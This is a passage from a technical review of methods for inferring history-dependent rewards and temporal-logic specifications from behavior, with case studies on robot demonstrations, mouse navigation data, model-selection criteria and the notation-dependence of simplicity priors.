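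### The strictest formula within a size limit

Roy and colleagues don't use probabilities. Their method looks for a formula that holds for every example, has at most n symbols, and is as strict as possible: no other formula within the limit fits the examples and allows a strictly smaller set of sequences. Strictness rules out the formula "true" whenever something more specific fits, and the size limit rules out long formulas that just list the examples. The idea comes from Avellaneda and Petrenko's work on finite automata.

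The algorithm starts with "true" and repeatedly uses a SAT solver to find another formula that fits. If the new formula is stricter, it replaces the current one. Otherwise, the algorithm generates a sequence as an artificial negative example, which narrows the search. It stops when no stricter formula remains. On average, the algorithm was about three times as fast as a version that used only artificial negative examples.

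There is often more than one answer, because two formulas can each allow something that the other forbids. Roy and colleagues' algorithm returns only one. The answer also depends on the length limit n. If n is five symbols, no number of demonstrations could lead to the towel formula above. The limit, which someone has to choose, therefore acts as a prior that gives longer formulas zero probability.

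Unlike the random-agent score, the method also doesn't take the environment into account. In the corridor, an agent in A can only step into C, so every trajectory that starts in A satisfies X C. Since a random agent satisfies X C with probability 1, the formula saves 0 bits under the random-agent score. By Roy and colleagues' criterion, however, X C is informative, because it excludes many sequences of locations that the layout already makes impossible. The method can therefore use part of the limited formula length to describe the corridor instead of the agent's goal.

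### Detours as evidence

A demonstration also provides evidence about the easier paths that the demonstrator did not take. *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) assumes that the demonstrator satisfies a formula at close to the lowest possible cost. Any much lower-cost trajectory must then violate the formula, so it can serve as a negative example without anyone demonstrating it.

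Suppose a wet robot stands three steps from a charger but takes seven steps to reach it, going by way of the towel. The formula F charger is short and true of this trajectory, but it explains the trajectory poorly, because a robot whose only goal was to reach the charger would have taken the three-step path. If the formula also includes the towel requirement, the seven-step path may be the shortest one that satisfies it.

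Chou and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, their method returns the shortest formula consistent with the demonstrations, if one exists. The formula "True" is no longer chosen by default, because a consistent formula must now explain the cost of the path as well as its success. The method also learns the regions the labels refer to, such as the area around a cup, but it needs the number of regions as input. Chou and colleagues applied it to a seven-joint robot arm and a quadrotor, and report that it outperformed other methods that learn from positive examples.

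This remedy depends on the planner. If the robot went to the towel because it was exploring or lost, the observer would wrongly infer a requirement from the same detour.

### Whole policies as examples

In *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, Roy, Pote and colleagues (2025) learn formulas that include a probability, such as "F b holds with probability above 0.97". Each example is a whole policy, labeled good or bad and represented by the Markov chain it produces in the environment. They search formulas in order of size and return the shortest one that separates the good policies from the bad.

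The method was tested on a frozen lake, an 8 × 8 grid where the agent often slips sideways. In one task, the agent had to reach campsite a and then campsite b, written F(a ∧ F b). The good policies succeeded at least 95% of the time and the bad ones between 50% and 90%. From ten policies, the method learned only that F b should hold with probability above 0.97. From larger samples, it learned that F a should hold with probability above 0.94 and F b above 0.97.

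Neither result includes the order of the campsites, and F b on its own needs no memory. This is probably because the bad policies were weaker attempts at the same task. They differed from the good ones in how often they reached the campsites, so the shortest formula that separates the two groups needs to refer only to that. The formula reasonably describes the difference between the policies, but someone who took it for the agent's goal would miss the history dependence.

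### Asking about particular trajectories

In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, Roy and Huang (2026) let the learner choose its own examples. The learner keeps a list of all formulas up to a size limit that agree with the answers so far, and starts with one of the shortest. It then constructs a trajectory on which this formula and another candidate disagree, and asks a teacher whether the trajectory is acceptable. Either answer eliminates at least one of the two formulas.

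Roy and Huang tested 36 target formulas with a simulated teacher. For 20 of them, the learner could query the teacher about any sequence of events. For the other 16, it could query only sequences that were possible in one of four simulated environments. When the learner compared its formula with every other remaining candidate, it always found the target or an equivalent formula. After ten initial examples, it needed an average of 6.2 more queries when sequences were unrestricted and 2.5 when they were limited to an environment, even with up to 5.1 million candidate formulas.

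Two formulas are "equivalent" in an environment only in the sense that they agree on every trajectory that can occur there. The learner returned the target formula in just 30 of 80 runs. In one environment, a taxi has to pick up a passenger and deliver them. The formula F g requires a delivery, while F(p ∧ F g) requires a pickup followed by a delivery. Since the taxi cannot deliver a passenger it has not picked up, the formulas agree on every possible trajectory, and no question can distinguish them. Only F(p ∧ F g) refers to a sequence of events, but a learner that prefers short formulas will return F g.

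Such ties were common. In a typical run in one environment, the learner discarded about 300 rival formulas because they gave the same result as its current formula on every possible trajectory.

Random trajectories were a poor substitute for chosen ones. When the learner compared only the three highest-ranked rivals in each round, it often stopped too early, which left 135 wrong answers in the environments across the different ranking methods. Testing each of these answers on up to 300 random trajectories exposed only 21 of them.

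Roy and Huang also tested hints from the teacher. A wrong hint that only changed the order of the comparisons did no harm as long as the learner went through all the rivals. A wrong hint that removed formulas from the search reduced successful runs from 100 to 74 out of 100 for unrestricted sequences and from 80 to 43 out of 80 in the environments.

### What a preference for short formulas adds

Roy and Huang's experiments suggest how much a length prior should penalize each extra symbol. With size limits of six, seven and eight symbols, their learner generated on average about 56,000, 536,000 and 3.9 million formulas. A single run with a limit of nine generated 31.4 million. Each extra symbol multiplies the number of formulas by about eight, so a code that treats all formulas of the same size alike needs about 3 more bits per symbol.

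Adding the towel requirement to the other two takes seven symbols, including the extra "and", which raises the length penalty by about 21 bits. The number of demonstrations needed to offset this depends on how often the random agent obeys the towel rule by chance. If half of its trajectories that avoid lava and reach a charger also obey the rule, each perfect demonstration adds 1 bit of evidence for the longer formula, so about 21 are needed. If only one in eight obeys it, each demonstration adds 3 bits and seven are enough. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues needed only five demonstrations because they used a small grammar instead of a length penalty.

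The demonstrations also have to include the robot getting wet. If it never does, the towel rule holds in every demonstration, but so does G ¬water, which means the robot never touches water. That formula has two symbols instead of six, and it is stricter, because a robot that never touches water can't break the towel rule. Length and likelihood then both favor G ¬water, which needs no memory, regardless of what the robot would have done after getting wet.

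A length prior adds little when a grammar or a set of templates already keeps the formulas short and the likelihood favors stricter formulas. Shah and colleagues recovered most of their formulas with a prior that favored longer ones. A length prior matters most when competing formulas have the same likelihood.

The choice between a state-based and a history-dependent explanation can depend on how such a tie is broken. Suppose an agent in the corridor always starts in A and always returns to A. The formula G ¬B fits, and so does (G ¬A) ∨ (G ¬B), where ∨ means "or". The longer formula is history-dependent, since it requires the agent to stick to whichever room it visits first. Every trajectory that starts in A satisfies both formulas or neither, so the formulas always get the same score. With 3 bits per symbol, the prior favors G ¬B by 9 bits, a factor of about 500, and more runs from A never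 change this. A single run that started in B could separate the two explanations. If the agent moved to A and stayed there, it would satisfy neither formula as written, but it would clearly not be sticking to its first room.

### Whether shorter formulas need less memory

A shorter formula does not always need less memory, although it does in the examples above. The formula ¬door U key, which forbids opening a door before finding the key, has three symbols. If the state records only the robot's location, the robot has to remember whether it has found the key. The formula G(¬lava ∧ ¬pit ∧ ¬fire ∧ ¬ice) has eight symbols but needs no memory, because a state-based penalty on the four hazards is enough. At 3 bits per symbol, a length prior would make the key rule about 30,000 times more probable than the hazard rule.

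Formulas of the same length can also need very different amounts of memory. Suppose an agent has to visit four places. In any order, the formula is

F a ∧ F b ∧ F c ∧ F d,

and in a fixed order it is

F(a ∧ F(b ∧ F(c ∧ F d))).

The formula for visiting four places in any order and the formula for visiting them in a fixed order both have 11 symbols, so a length prior gives them the same probability. An automaton needs 16 nodes to track the visits in any order, one for each set of places already visited, but only five for the fixed order, one for each stage of the task. A prior on the number of nodes would therefore strongly favor the fixed order. The gap can be much wider for other formulas. Roy and colleagues note that the smallest automaton for an LTL formula can be doubly exponential in the formula's length.

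## A test on mouse behavior: comparing rewards with and without history

Since nobody knows a mouse's true reward, an observer can test inferred rewards by comparing how well those with and without history predict new behavior. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison on recordings of mice, using a model called SWIRL (switching inverse reinforcement learning). The paper describes SWIRL as the first IRL model with history-dependent policies and rewards, although Topper and colleagues had already inferred reward machines from behavior in 2024.

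### Rewards that switch between hidden modes

SWIRL assumes that an animal is always in one of a few modes, such as looking for water or heading home, and that each mode z has its own reward r_z. The recordings don't show the mode, so the model infers it.

History can enter in two places. The next mode depends on the current one and can also depend on the animal's location. Within a mode, the reward and the policy can depend on the last L locations, including the current one. Ke and colleagues compared four versions:

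| Version | The next mode depends on | The reward depends on |
|---|---|---|
| I-1 | Current mode | Current location |
| I-2 | Current mode | Current and previous location |
| S-1 | Current mode and location | Current location |
| S-2 | Current mode and location | Current and previous location |

I-1 corresponds to the model in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023).

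The planner is Boltzmann-rational. In each mode it plans as if that mode would last forever, although the model includes switches between modes. In a reward machine, by contrast, the agent plans for the node changes its actions will cause.

Ke and colleagues fit the model by expectation-maximization, which repeats two steps until the estimates settle:

1. Use the current rewards to compute a policy for each mode, then work out how probable each mode is at each moment of the recording.
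2. Use these probabilities to adjust the rewards and the switching between modes, so that the recorded actions become more likely.

They fit each version to 80% of the trajectories and computed the log-likelihood of the held-out 20%, summing over all possible sequences of modes. A longer history never fits the training data worse, but it improves predictions on the held-out data only if the patterns the model learned from it also hold in new trajectories.

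### Results in a grid, a labyrinth and an empty arena

The simulated grid had 5 × 5 cells, and the data consisted of 200 trajectories of 500 steps each. The agent alternated between a home mode, with a reward at one cell, and a water mode, with a reward for entering or leaving the water cell but not for staying there. It tended to change modes after reaching its current goal. Only S-2 recovered the true rewards accurately. S-1 and S-2 both identified the agent's mode reliably, and I-1 and I-2 did so less reliably.

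The labyrinth data came from an earlier experiment in which ten thirsty mice moved freely in the dark for seven hours. The maze is a binary tree with 127 nodes, and a port at one end gave water at most once every 90 seconds. Ke and colleagues cut the recordings into 238 trajectories of 500 steps. With three modes, which they interpreted as water, home and explore, both kinds of history dependence improved the held-out fit. L = 4 predicted best among values of L from 1 to 4. They still present L = 2 as their main result, because longer windows produced similar reward maps and divided the trajectories into similar modes.

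In the third dataset, mice wandered around an empty arena without any explicit reward. The recordings consist of "syllables", short units of behavior such as grooming or sniffing. The state is the current syllable and the action is the next one. Ke and colleagues kept the nine most frequent syllables and merged repeats, which left 159 trajectories of 300 steps. L = 1 consistently beat L = 2, and they preferred S-1 with five modes. The correlation between its reward maps and dopamine levels ranged from 0.04 to 0.48 across modes. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.3 between inferred rewards and dopamine in spontaneous mouse behavior.

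Ke and colleagues propose using SWIRL to test hypotheses, since the version that predicts best may most accurately reflect the structure of the data. By this standard, behavior in the labyrinth depends on more than two locations, while spontaneous behavior appears Markovian at the level of actions.

They also caution that merging repeated syllables and dropping rare ones makes the time between steps uneven, which could hide an effect of history. They add that a mouse in the labyrinth may rely on its recent path because it does not know the whole maze.

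### Why two locations add no memory

In the grid and the labyrinth, the rewards depend on locations and not on actions. With L = 2, the long-run value of action a in mode z is

Q_z(sₜ₋₁, sₜ, a) = r_z(sₜ₋₁, sₜ) + γ E[V_z(sₜ, sₜ₊₁)],

where V_z is the value of continuing from the next pair of locations, and the expectation E is over where action a may lead. The first term is the same for every action, so it cancels when the planner normalizes the probabilities. The second term depends only on the current location and the action. The policy within each mode is therefore stationary, even though the model's notation allows it to depend on the previous location.

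The reward r_z(sₜ₋₁, sₜ) depends only on the latest move, so it counts as state-based. Ke and colleagues call it non-Markovian because they contrast it with a reward that depends on a single location. The grid experiment therefore shows that SWIRL can recover a reward for transitions. It doesn't test whether SWIRL can detect memory within a mode, since the simulated agent had no such memory.

In general, a location-based reward with a window of L lets the policy use L − 2 earlier locations. For the labyrinth, if every action leads to a neighboring node, the policies have the following numbers of free probabilities:

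| L | Earlier locations the policy can use | Free action probabilities per mode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 125 |
| 2 | 0 | 125 |
| 3 | 1 | 374 |
| 4 | 2 | 862 |

The first two rows are equal because the maze is a tree. A stationary policy determines only how the values of a junction's neighbors differ. In a maze without loops, an observer can assign these values outward from the center without conflict, then find a reward on single locations that produces them. The better fit of L = 2 must therefore come either from actions that leave the mouse in place, which only L = 2 can reward separately, or from the fitting procedure.

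Ke and colleagues also interpret the rewards at the water port. In explore mode, on a scale from 0 to 1, the inferred reward is 0.7 for arriving at the port, 0.4 for staying and 1.0 for leaving. They note that this makes sense for a mouse that has to wait 90 seconds for more water. But potential shaping can make the reward for staying higher than the reward for leaving without changing the predicted behavior. With their discount factor of 0.95, a potential of 0.7 on the port changes the three rewards to about 1.37, 0.37 and 0.30.

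### Memory in the mouse and memory in its reward

The results for L = 3 and L = 4 are better evidence of memory, because those policies can depend on where the mouse came from. However, SWIRL derives its policy from the reward, so if the mouse uses its recent path for any reason, the model can reproduce this within a mode only by making the reward depend on the path.

A mouse might tend to keep moving in the same direction, whatever its goal. Or it might use its path to work out where it is in the dark, which is close to Ke and colleagues' explanation. Or three modes might be too few, so that the recent path gives extra information about the mouse's current goal. In all three cases, a reward for reaching water or home could still be state-based.

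The 90-second rule doesn't require a history-dependent reward either. If the state includes the port's timer, a reward for drinking depends only on the current state and action. The mouse can't see the timer, so it has to remember when it last drank. A window of four locations is probably too short to hold that information, so the modes would have to represent it.

Zhu and colleagues studied a task in which the need for memory is easier to explain. Nine mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water, and the correct spout changed after a mouse had been choosing well for a while. They defined the state as the mouse's choices and their outcomes over the last few trials. The fit to held-out data was best with three trials of history, which gives 64 possible states, and fell with longer histories, which give 256 or more. Even a mouse that wanted only water would need this memory,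 because past outcomes are its only clue to which spout is working.

Zhu and colleagues include the history in the state, so their rewards are state-based under that definition. They chose this definition to avoid modeling the hidden spout explicitly. *Implications of hierarchical Markov models of behavior* (2026) makes a similar point about models that predict an animal's next action from its previous one. These models fit into reinforcement learning only if the state includes past actions, and they describe behavior without explaining why it occurs.

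### Other models of the labyrinth mice

Several models fit the labyrinth data with state-based rewards and account for history in another part of the model. In *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022) represent the reward as a weighted sum of maps, each of which assigns a number to every location, and let the weights drift smoothly over time. From 200 similar trajectories of thirsty mice, they recovered a water map and a home map, and found that home became more rewarding than water after about six seconds. The trajectories all start at home, so elapsed time can stand in for what a mouse has already done, such as drinking.

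Zhu and colleagues replaced the drifting weights with sudden switches between modes, and their model predicted held-out labyrinth trajectories better. In it, the next mode depends only on the current one. The same change from thirst to heading home can be modeled as a smooth function of time or as a random switch, and neither model needs a reward that depends on past locations.

Three of the researchers behind SWIRL later worked on *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (Wang, Ke and colleagues, 2025), which divides the labyrinth trajectories into water, home and exploration modes and gives each mode a reward that depends on the current location and action. In a maze where the action determines the next node, such a reward can represent any reward on transitions, including those of S-2. The later model can therefore express the rewards described as history-dependent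 in SWIRL without using history within a mode.

*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) separates history from reward more fully. Each mode has a state-based reward, and a neural network sets the modes' weights from the trajectory so far. In a simulated test, an agent became more likely to switch goals each time it hit a barrier, and this history affected only the switching. The new model predicted held-out behavior best, but a model with memoryless switching did almost as well, so held-out fit gave only weak evidence that the number of barrier hits mattered, even though it actually controlled the switching.

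On the same 238 labyrinth trajectories, Sheng and colleagues report a held-out log-likelihood of −0.65, compared with −0.73 for S-2. This comparison isn't fair evidence that history-dependent switching between state-based rewards is enough, because the network's input at each step includes the action that the model is supposed to predict. If a mouse turns left or right at random, a prediction made without knowing the turn scores log 0.5 = −0.69, whereas a network that receives the turn as input can select a "left" or "right" mode and score close to 0. More modes give it more opportunities to do this, and the score keeps rising, from −0.87 with one mode to −0.52 with six.

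### Held-out likelihood as a rule for choosing memory

Held-out fit penalizes a model for each parameter it estimates from the data. An unnecessary parameter fits some of the noise in the training data, so on average it raises the log-likelihood of that data by about 0.7 bits and lowers that of an equally large new sample by the same amount. The model with more parameters therefore needs an advantage of about 1.4 bits per extra parameter on the training data to do better on new data. BIC requires an advantage of ½ log₂ n bits per extra parameter, where n is the number of observations.

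The held-out rule often selects a model with memory when the agent has none, if that model has only a few extra parameters. Suppose an agent in the corridor tosses a fair coin at C. One model estimates a single probability of turning to A, and another estimates a separate probability for each previous room. With one 80/20 split, the rule selects the model with memory about 42% of the time, however long the record is. Averaging over several splits reduces this error rate but doesn't bring it to zero. Under BIC, the error rate falls to zero as the record grows.

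Held-out fit and BIC also give different answers on real data. For the labyrinth, Zhu and colleagues tried one to four modes. Held-out fit improved as they added modes, while BIC was best with two. The two rules could also differ on the history length, L. Moving from L = 2 to L = 4 with three modes adds about 2,200 free action probabilities, and the training set has about 95,000 steps. By a rough calculation, selecting L = 4 would take an improvement in training fit of more than 0.03 bits per step under the held-out rule and more than 0.19 under BIC. Ke and colleagues chose L by held-out fit, so their result doesn't show whether the longer history would still be selected under a stricter penalty.

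A prior on description length can penalize a reward even when nothing has to be estimated. For example, if an observer writes down the two-node patrol machine in advance, with all its rewards fixed, held-out fit doesn't penalize the extra node, but the corridor code adds 12 bits for it.

In the spontaneous behavior, the held-out rule may have rejected a real effect of memory. The rewards in that dataset include the action, so L = 2 lets the policy use the previous syllable. With nine syllables, no repeats and five modes, this raises the number of free action probabilities from 315 to 2,520, with only about 38,000 training steps to estimate them. Errors in estimating the extra probabilities would worsen predictions on new data by about 0.04 bits per step. L = 2 would therefore score worse even if the previous syllable carried almost 0.04 bits of information about the next one. The result is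 evidence against a strong effect of the previous syllable, but only weak evidence about whether it has a small effect or whether syllables further back matter. The selected model also has some memory, since its five hidden modes carry information from earlier in the trajectory.

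## How the ranking depends on the way states and rewards are written down

Zhu and colleagues put a mouse's last few trials into the state, so the rewards they inferred were state-based, whereas Ke and colleagues kept past locations out of the state and let the reward depend on them. Both are legitimate ways to model a mouse, but an observer who counts only the bits in the reward will rate them very differently. The rating also depends on the notation for the reward. One history-dependent reward discussed below takes 33 bits as a formula and more than 22,000 bits as a table of nodes.

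### Memory in the states or in the reward

A history-dependent reward with finite memory becomes state-based once the states record enough of the past. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) gives conditions for this conversion. Each state of the new MDP has to stand for one state of the original process, with the same available actions and transition probabilities, and matching sequences of states have to earn the same rewards. For example, if the agent gets a reward only the first time it achieves a goal, the new states need one extra bit to record whether it has done so before.

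One process can have many such MDPs. Thiébaux and colleagues compare slow translations that search for the fewest states with fast ones that produce more states than necessary. A crude translation of the corridor patrol might record the last two rooms, although the last one is enough. The number of states therefore depends on the translation as well as on the reward.

The corridor code assigned 4 bits to a state-based reward that predicts a coin toss at C, and 16 bits to the two-node patrol machine. These figures treat the three locations as the states. Suppose the observer instead starts with the augmented states, so that the record shows the last room next to each location. A state-based reward then needs a value for each combination of last room and location entered, which takes 6 bits, plus 1 bit to say that the reward has a single node. The patrol reward and a reward of zero everywhere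 both take 7 bits, because each has a table of six entries. Memory no longer adds any bits, so the patrol reward ranks higher after one correct turn instead of thirteen.

The missing bits are in the description of the states. The observer can describe the record of the last room in the same format as the nodes of a machine, using 3 bits for the number of possible values, 1 bit for the starting value and 6 bits for how each value changes when the agent enters each location, for a total of 10 bits. If the states contain no such record, the observer needs only 1 bit to say so.

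| Explanation | Bits for the states | Bits for the reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss, three locations | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Patrol, three locations and a two-node reward | 1 | 16 | 17 |
| Patrol, augmented states and a state-based reward | 10 | 7 | 17 |
| Coin toss, augmented states | 10 | 7 | 17 |

When the description includes the states, the patrol takes 17 bits wherever the memory is stored, which is again 12 bits more than the simplest description of the coin toss. An observer who counts only the reward gets a gap of either 12 bits or zero, depending on what the person who prepared the data chose to record.

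### The invariance theorem and its constant

Kolmogorov complexity appears to avoid this problem, because it allows every possible description instead of one notation. It still depends on the programming language, but the invariance theorem limits how much. For any two general-purpose languages U and V, there is a constant c such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every object x.

The proof uses an interpreter for V written in U. The interpreter followed by any V program is a U program with the same output, so K_U(x) is at most K_V(x) plus the length of the interpreter. Swapping U and V gives the bound in the other direction, so c can be the length of the longer of the two interpreters.

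The constant does not depend on x, so it is negligible for objects whose shortest descriptions are millions of bits long. But the patrol's memory takes 12 bits, less than two typed characters, and an interpreter of only 100 characters takes 800 bits. Changing the language can also lengthen the shortest program for one reward while shortening the program for the other, so the gap between them can change by as much as the combined length of the two interpreters. If a new language added 800 bits to the gap, the patrol machine would need more than 800 correct turns to get ahead instead of 13.

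A language that reverses the ranking is easy to build. Given any general-purpose language U, we can define a language V in which the program 0 prints the patrol machine and any program that starts with 1 runs the rest of its text as a U program. V can compute everything that U can. The patrol machine takes 1 bit in V, which makes it simpler than any state-based reward, and every other reward takes at most 1 bit more than it did in U.

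The choice of language can affect the ranking even if an observer excludes contrived languages like V. The proof that simplicity cannot separate an agent's planner from its reward also assumes a "reasonable" language, but several languages could meet that description. For example, neither a language for analyzing time series nor one for describing static scenes was designed to favor an answer about the agent's reward, yet the first may have a built-in command for the previous value of a variable, while the second would need extra code to store that value.

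### Whether any measure of simplicity is objective

*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) examines an ambitious attempt to make simplicity objective. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed predicting data by averaging over all programs, giving shorter programs more weight. Supporters often cite the invariance theorem as evidence that the choice of programming language hardly matters.

Sterkenburg replies that the order of the choices matters. If we fix two languages and then examine longer and longer sequences, the two complexities per symbol converge, but if we fix a sequence first and then choose the languages, the difference between the two complexities "can be literally anything". Comparing rewards falls under the second case, because a reward for the patrol is a fixed, short object. More turns at C lengthen the record but not the reward.

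Sterkenburg also questions whether short programs are essential to Solomonoff's method. In the usual construction, a universal machine reads random bits from a fair coin, so a program of k bits has probability 2^(−k) and shorter programs get more weight. But a theorem shows that many other random sources, combined with suitable universal machines, yield exactly the same class of priors, and these sources need not weight programs by length. The method is guaranteed to eventually predict any computable pattern because it gives every computable hypothesis some weight, and Sterkenburg sees nothing that simplicity adds to this.

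In practice the observer has to use a computable code, and since every prior corresponds to a code, any prior can be described as a preference for simplicity. Calling a code an approximation of Kolmogorov complexity does not narrow the choice. Sterkenburg points out that for any computable method, someone could choose a universal machine and a limit on computation that make the method count as an approximation. He concludes that arguments for one "natural" language are arguments for particular assumptions about the data, and that researchers would do better to examine those assumptions directly.

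Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, defend Solomonoff's approach but concede that any prior can count as a simplicity bias and that universal priors can distribute probability arbitrarily over sequences of a given length. They therefore measure simplicity relative to an observer rather than absolutely. They give the universal machine access to everything the observer already knows, which they call the observer's information vantage point, and favor programs that are short given that information. They prove that another predictor can do substantially better than this method only if its code contains information about the data that the observer lacks.

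The number of bits needed to describe the patrolling guard's memory therefore depends on the observer's background. Someone who has studied hundreds of patrolling guards could refer to "the usual patrol" in a few bits, while someone who has studied only plants leaning towards light would have to spell out the rule. This plausibly explains why informed people disagree, and it gives a reason to include past experience in a code. However, the theorem concerns prediction, and it holds only up to a constant that depends on the universal machine. If two rewards predict the same behavior, their ranking therefore depends on the observer's background and the machine.

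### A short formula that needs 1,024 nodes

The difference between notations can be much larger than 12 bits. Suppose an agent gets a reward whenever it was at a water port exactly 10 steps ago. Past temporal logic has an operator Y, "yesterday", which refers to the previous step. Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2024), in *LTLf+ and PPLTL+*, use it together with S, "since", in a logic whose temporal operators all look backwards. The condition for the reward is then

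Y Y Y Y Y Y Y Y Y Y port,

which has 11 symbols. At 3 bits per symbol, the rate estimated from Roy and Huang's experiments, it takes 33 bits.

A reward machine for the same reward needs 1,024 nodes. It must record whether the agent was at the port on each of the previous 10 steps, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible histories. Each history needs its own node because, if two histories differ in what happened i steps ago, one of them earns a reward after another 10 − i steps and the other does not. All 1,024 histories can occur if the agent can stay at the port or step out and back in.

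Each of the 1,024 nodes needs one transition for "at the port" and one for "elsewhere", and each transition takes 10 bits to name the next node. The transition table takes 1,024 × 2 × 10 = 20,480 bits. The reward values and the other parts of the corridor code bring the total to about 22,560 bits.

A state-based reward for being at the port takes 3 bits in either notation. A reward that depends on memory takes 30 more bits with the formula, so about 31 two-way choices could offset the difference if memory predicted all of them and the state-based reward predicted none. With the table, the memory-based reward would need more than 22,000 such choices. In the labyrinth experiment, a mouse would have to make perfectly predictable choices throughout at least 45 trajectories of 500 steps each.

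Most of the table is redundant, because the 1,024 nodes are the possible settings of ten yes-or-no variables, and at each step every variable copies the one before it. An observer can write down these ten copying rules instead of listing the nodes. Aminof and colleagues note that a program can always turn a past formula into a factored automaton like this one in linear time. The large number comes from naming every node separately, as both Topper and colleagues' prior and the corridor code do.

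Temporal logic formulas about the past, which use "since", can express the same properties of finite sequences as formulas about the future, which use "until". The smallest deterministic automaton is at most exponentially larger than a past formula, but it can be doubly exponentially larger than a future formula. Aminof and colleagues report that translating in either direction makes some formulas at least exponentially longer. A length prior can therefore change its ranking when the observer switches from "until" to "since".

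### A two-node machine that has no formula

The advantage can also go the other way. Suppose the agent gets a reward on every second visit to the port, where each time step at the port counts as a visit. A machine with two nodes, "odd" and "even", can track this by switching nodes on each visit. In the corridor code, with "at the port" and "elsewhere" as the events, this machine takes 12 bits: 3 for the number of nodes, 1 for the starting node, 4 for the transitions and 4 for the rewards.

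No formula of linear temporal logic, however long, expresses this reward. The logic can define only star-free sets of sequences, which are those that a regular expression can describe using "and", "or" and "not" but no operator for unlimited repetition. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) gives (aa)\*, the set of sequences containing an even number of a's and nothing else, as a standard example that is not star-free. If a formula could identify every second visit, it would also identify the even-length sequences among those in which the agent never leaves the port, and these form the same set as (aa)\*.

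The corridor patrol also alternates, but temporal logic can express it because entering A and entering B are different events. Entering A always puts the patrol machine in the node "A last", whichever node it was in before, so a formula only has to refer to the most recent room. Bergsträßer and colleagues give a short formula for the corresponding pattern, (ab)⁺, which repeats a and b in turn. In the machine for every second visit, the same event keeps switching the machine between its two nodes, so the current node depends on the count of all visits so far. Automata for star-free sets are "counter-free", which rules out this kind of cycle.

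| Reward | As a formula | As a table of nodes |
|---|---|---|
| At the port now | 1 symbol, 3 bits | 1 node, 3 bits |
| At the port exactly 10 steps ago | 11 symbols, 33 bits | 1,024 nodes, about 22,560 bits |
| Every second visit to the port | No formula | 2 nodes, 12 bits |

A prior over formulas assigns zero probability to a reward for every second visit, so no amount of behavior could lead the observer to infer it. The observer could approximate this reward with a formula that lists the second, fourth and sixth visits, and so on up to some limit, but a higher limit would require a longer formula. Either a richer logic or labels that distinguish odd from even visits would solve the problem. The labels are therefore part of the notation, even when the observer has to infer them from behavior.

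Even when a machine can be translated into a formula, the formula may be much longer than the machine's description. *On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic* (2022) gives a method for translating deterministic counter-free automata on infinite sequences into formulas whose length is at most triply exponential in the size of the automaton. Shorter formulas may exist.

Bergsträßer and colleagues study a third notation, transformers. They prove that some sets of sequences can be described by transformers exponentially smaller than any equivalent temporal-logic formula and doubly exponentially smaller than any equivalent finite automaton. Their proof uses transformers of size polynomial in N that count up to 2^(2^N). However, every transformer of the kind they study has an equivalent temporal-logic formula, so none of them can express "every second visit" either. An observer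 who measured a reward's simplicity by the size of the smallest such transformer would get another ranking.

These are worst cases, and many everyday rewards have short descriptions in all three notations. But the reward for a visit 10 steps ago is fairly ordinary, because a delayed payment or a medicine that takes effect after a fixed time has the same structure.

### Separating the environment's memory from the reward's

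One way to reduce the arbitrariness is to describe the environment's memory before looking for memory in the reward. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) does this for agents that see only part of their surroundings. It infers a reward machine and also a transition machine, which reads the same event labels but predicts the next observation instead of the reward.

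In one of their examples, an agent in a corridor gets a reward for entering a locked room. It needs a key from another room, and its observations show only which area it is in. Moving up from the corridor therefore earns a reward only sometimes, even though the observation and action are the same. Entering the room always earns the same amount, but the reward looks history-dependent because whether the door opens depends on history.

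Wu and colleagues handle this with a step they call observation supplement. They first infer the transition machine, then attach its current node to every observation in the data, so "in the corridor" becomes "in the corridor with the key" or "in the corridor without the key". They infer the reward machine after this step, so it no longer has to track whether the agent has the key.

They tested the step on a randomly generated 25 × 25 grid. A seven-node transition machine determined which marked cells the agent could enter, and a three-node reward machine determined the rewards.

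| Data | Reward machine with the step | Reward machine without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 traces | 2 nodes | 218 nodes |
| 10,000 traces | 2 nodes | 15 nodes |

The paper's text gives 3 nodes instead of 2 for the full method with 10,000 traces, but this difference is small compared with the effect of removing the step. With five labels, writing the transitions in a plain table takes about 8,470 bits for a 218-node machine and about 108 bits for the seven-node transition machine and the two-node reward machine together. An observer who skipped the step and used a prior on the number of nodes would conclude that the reward was extremely complex.

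Not all of this growth comes from the environment's memory. A machine with one node for each pair of nodes from the two true machines would have 7 × 3 = 21 nodes and could predict every reward. The 15-node machine found with more data is within this limit, but the 218-node machine is far above it. The algorithm builds a machine by merging nodes that appear to behave alike, and is guaranteed to find the smallest one only if the traces contain enough evidence to tell different nodes apart. With 1,000 traces, a lack of data probably explains most of the extra nodes.

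The method works only in deterministic environments, and its data include the rewards, which an observer of behavior does not have. But inferring the transition machine requires only observations, actions and labels, so an observer could infer it from recorded behavior, add its nodes to the observations, and then use IRL to look for any remaining memory in the reward.

### Fixing the states by the environment's dynamics

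This suggests that the state should contain exactly the information needed to predict what the environment will do next. Two histories count as the same state if every future observation has the same probability after both, under every sequence of actions. A reward is history-dependent if it distinguishes between histories that count as the same state.

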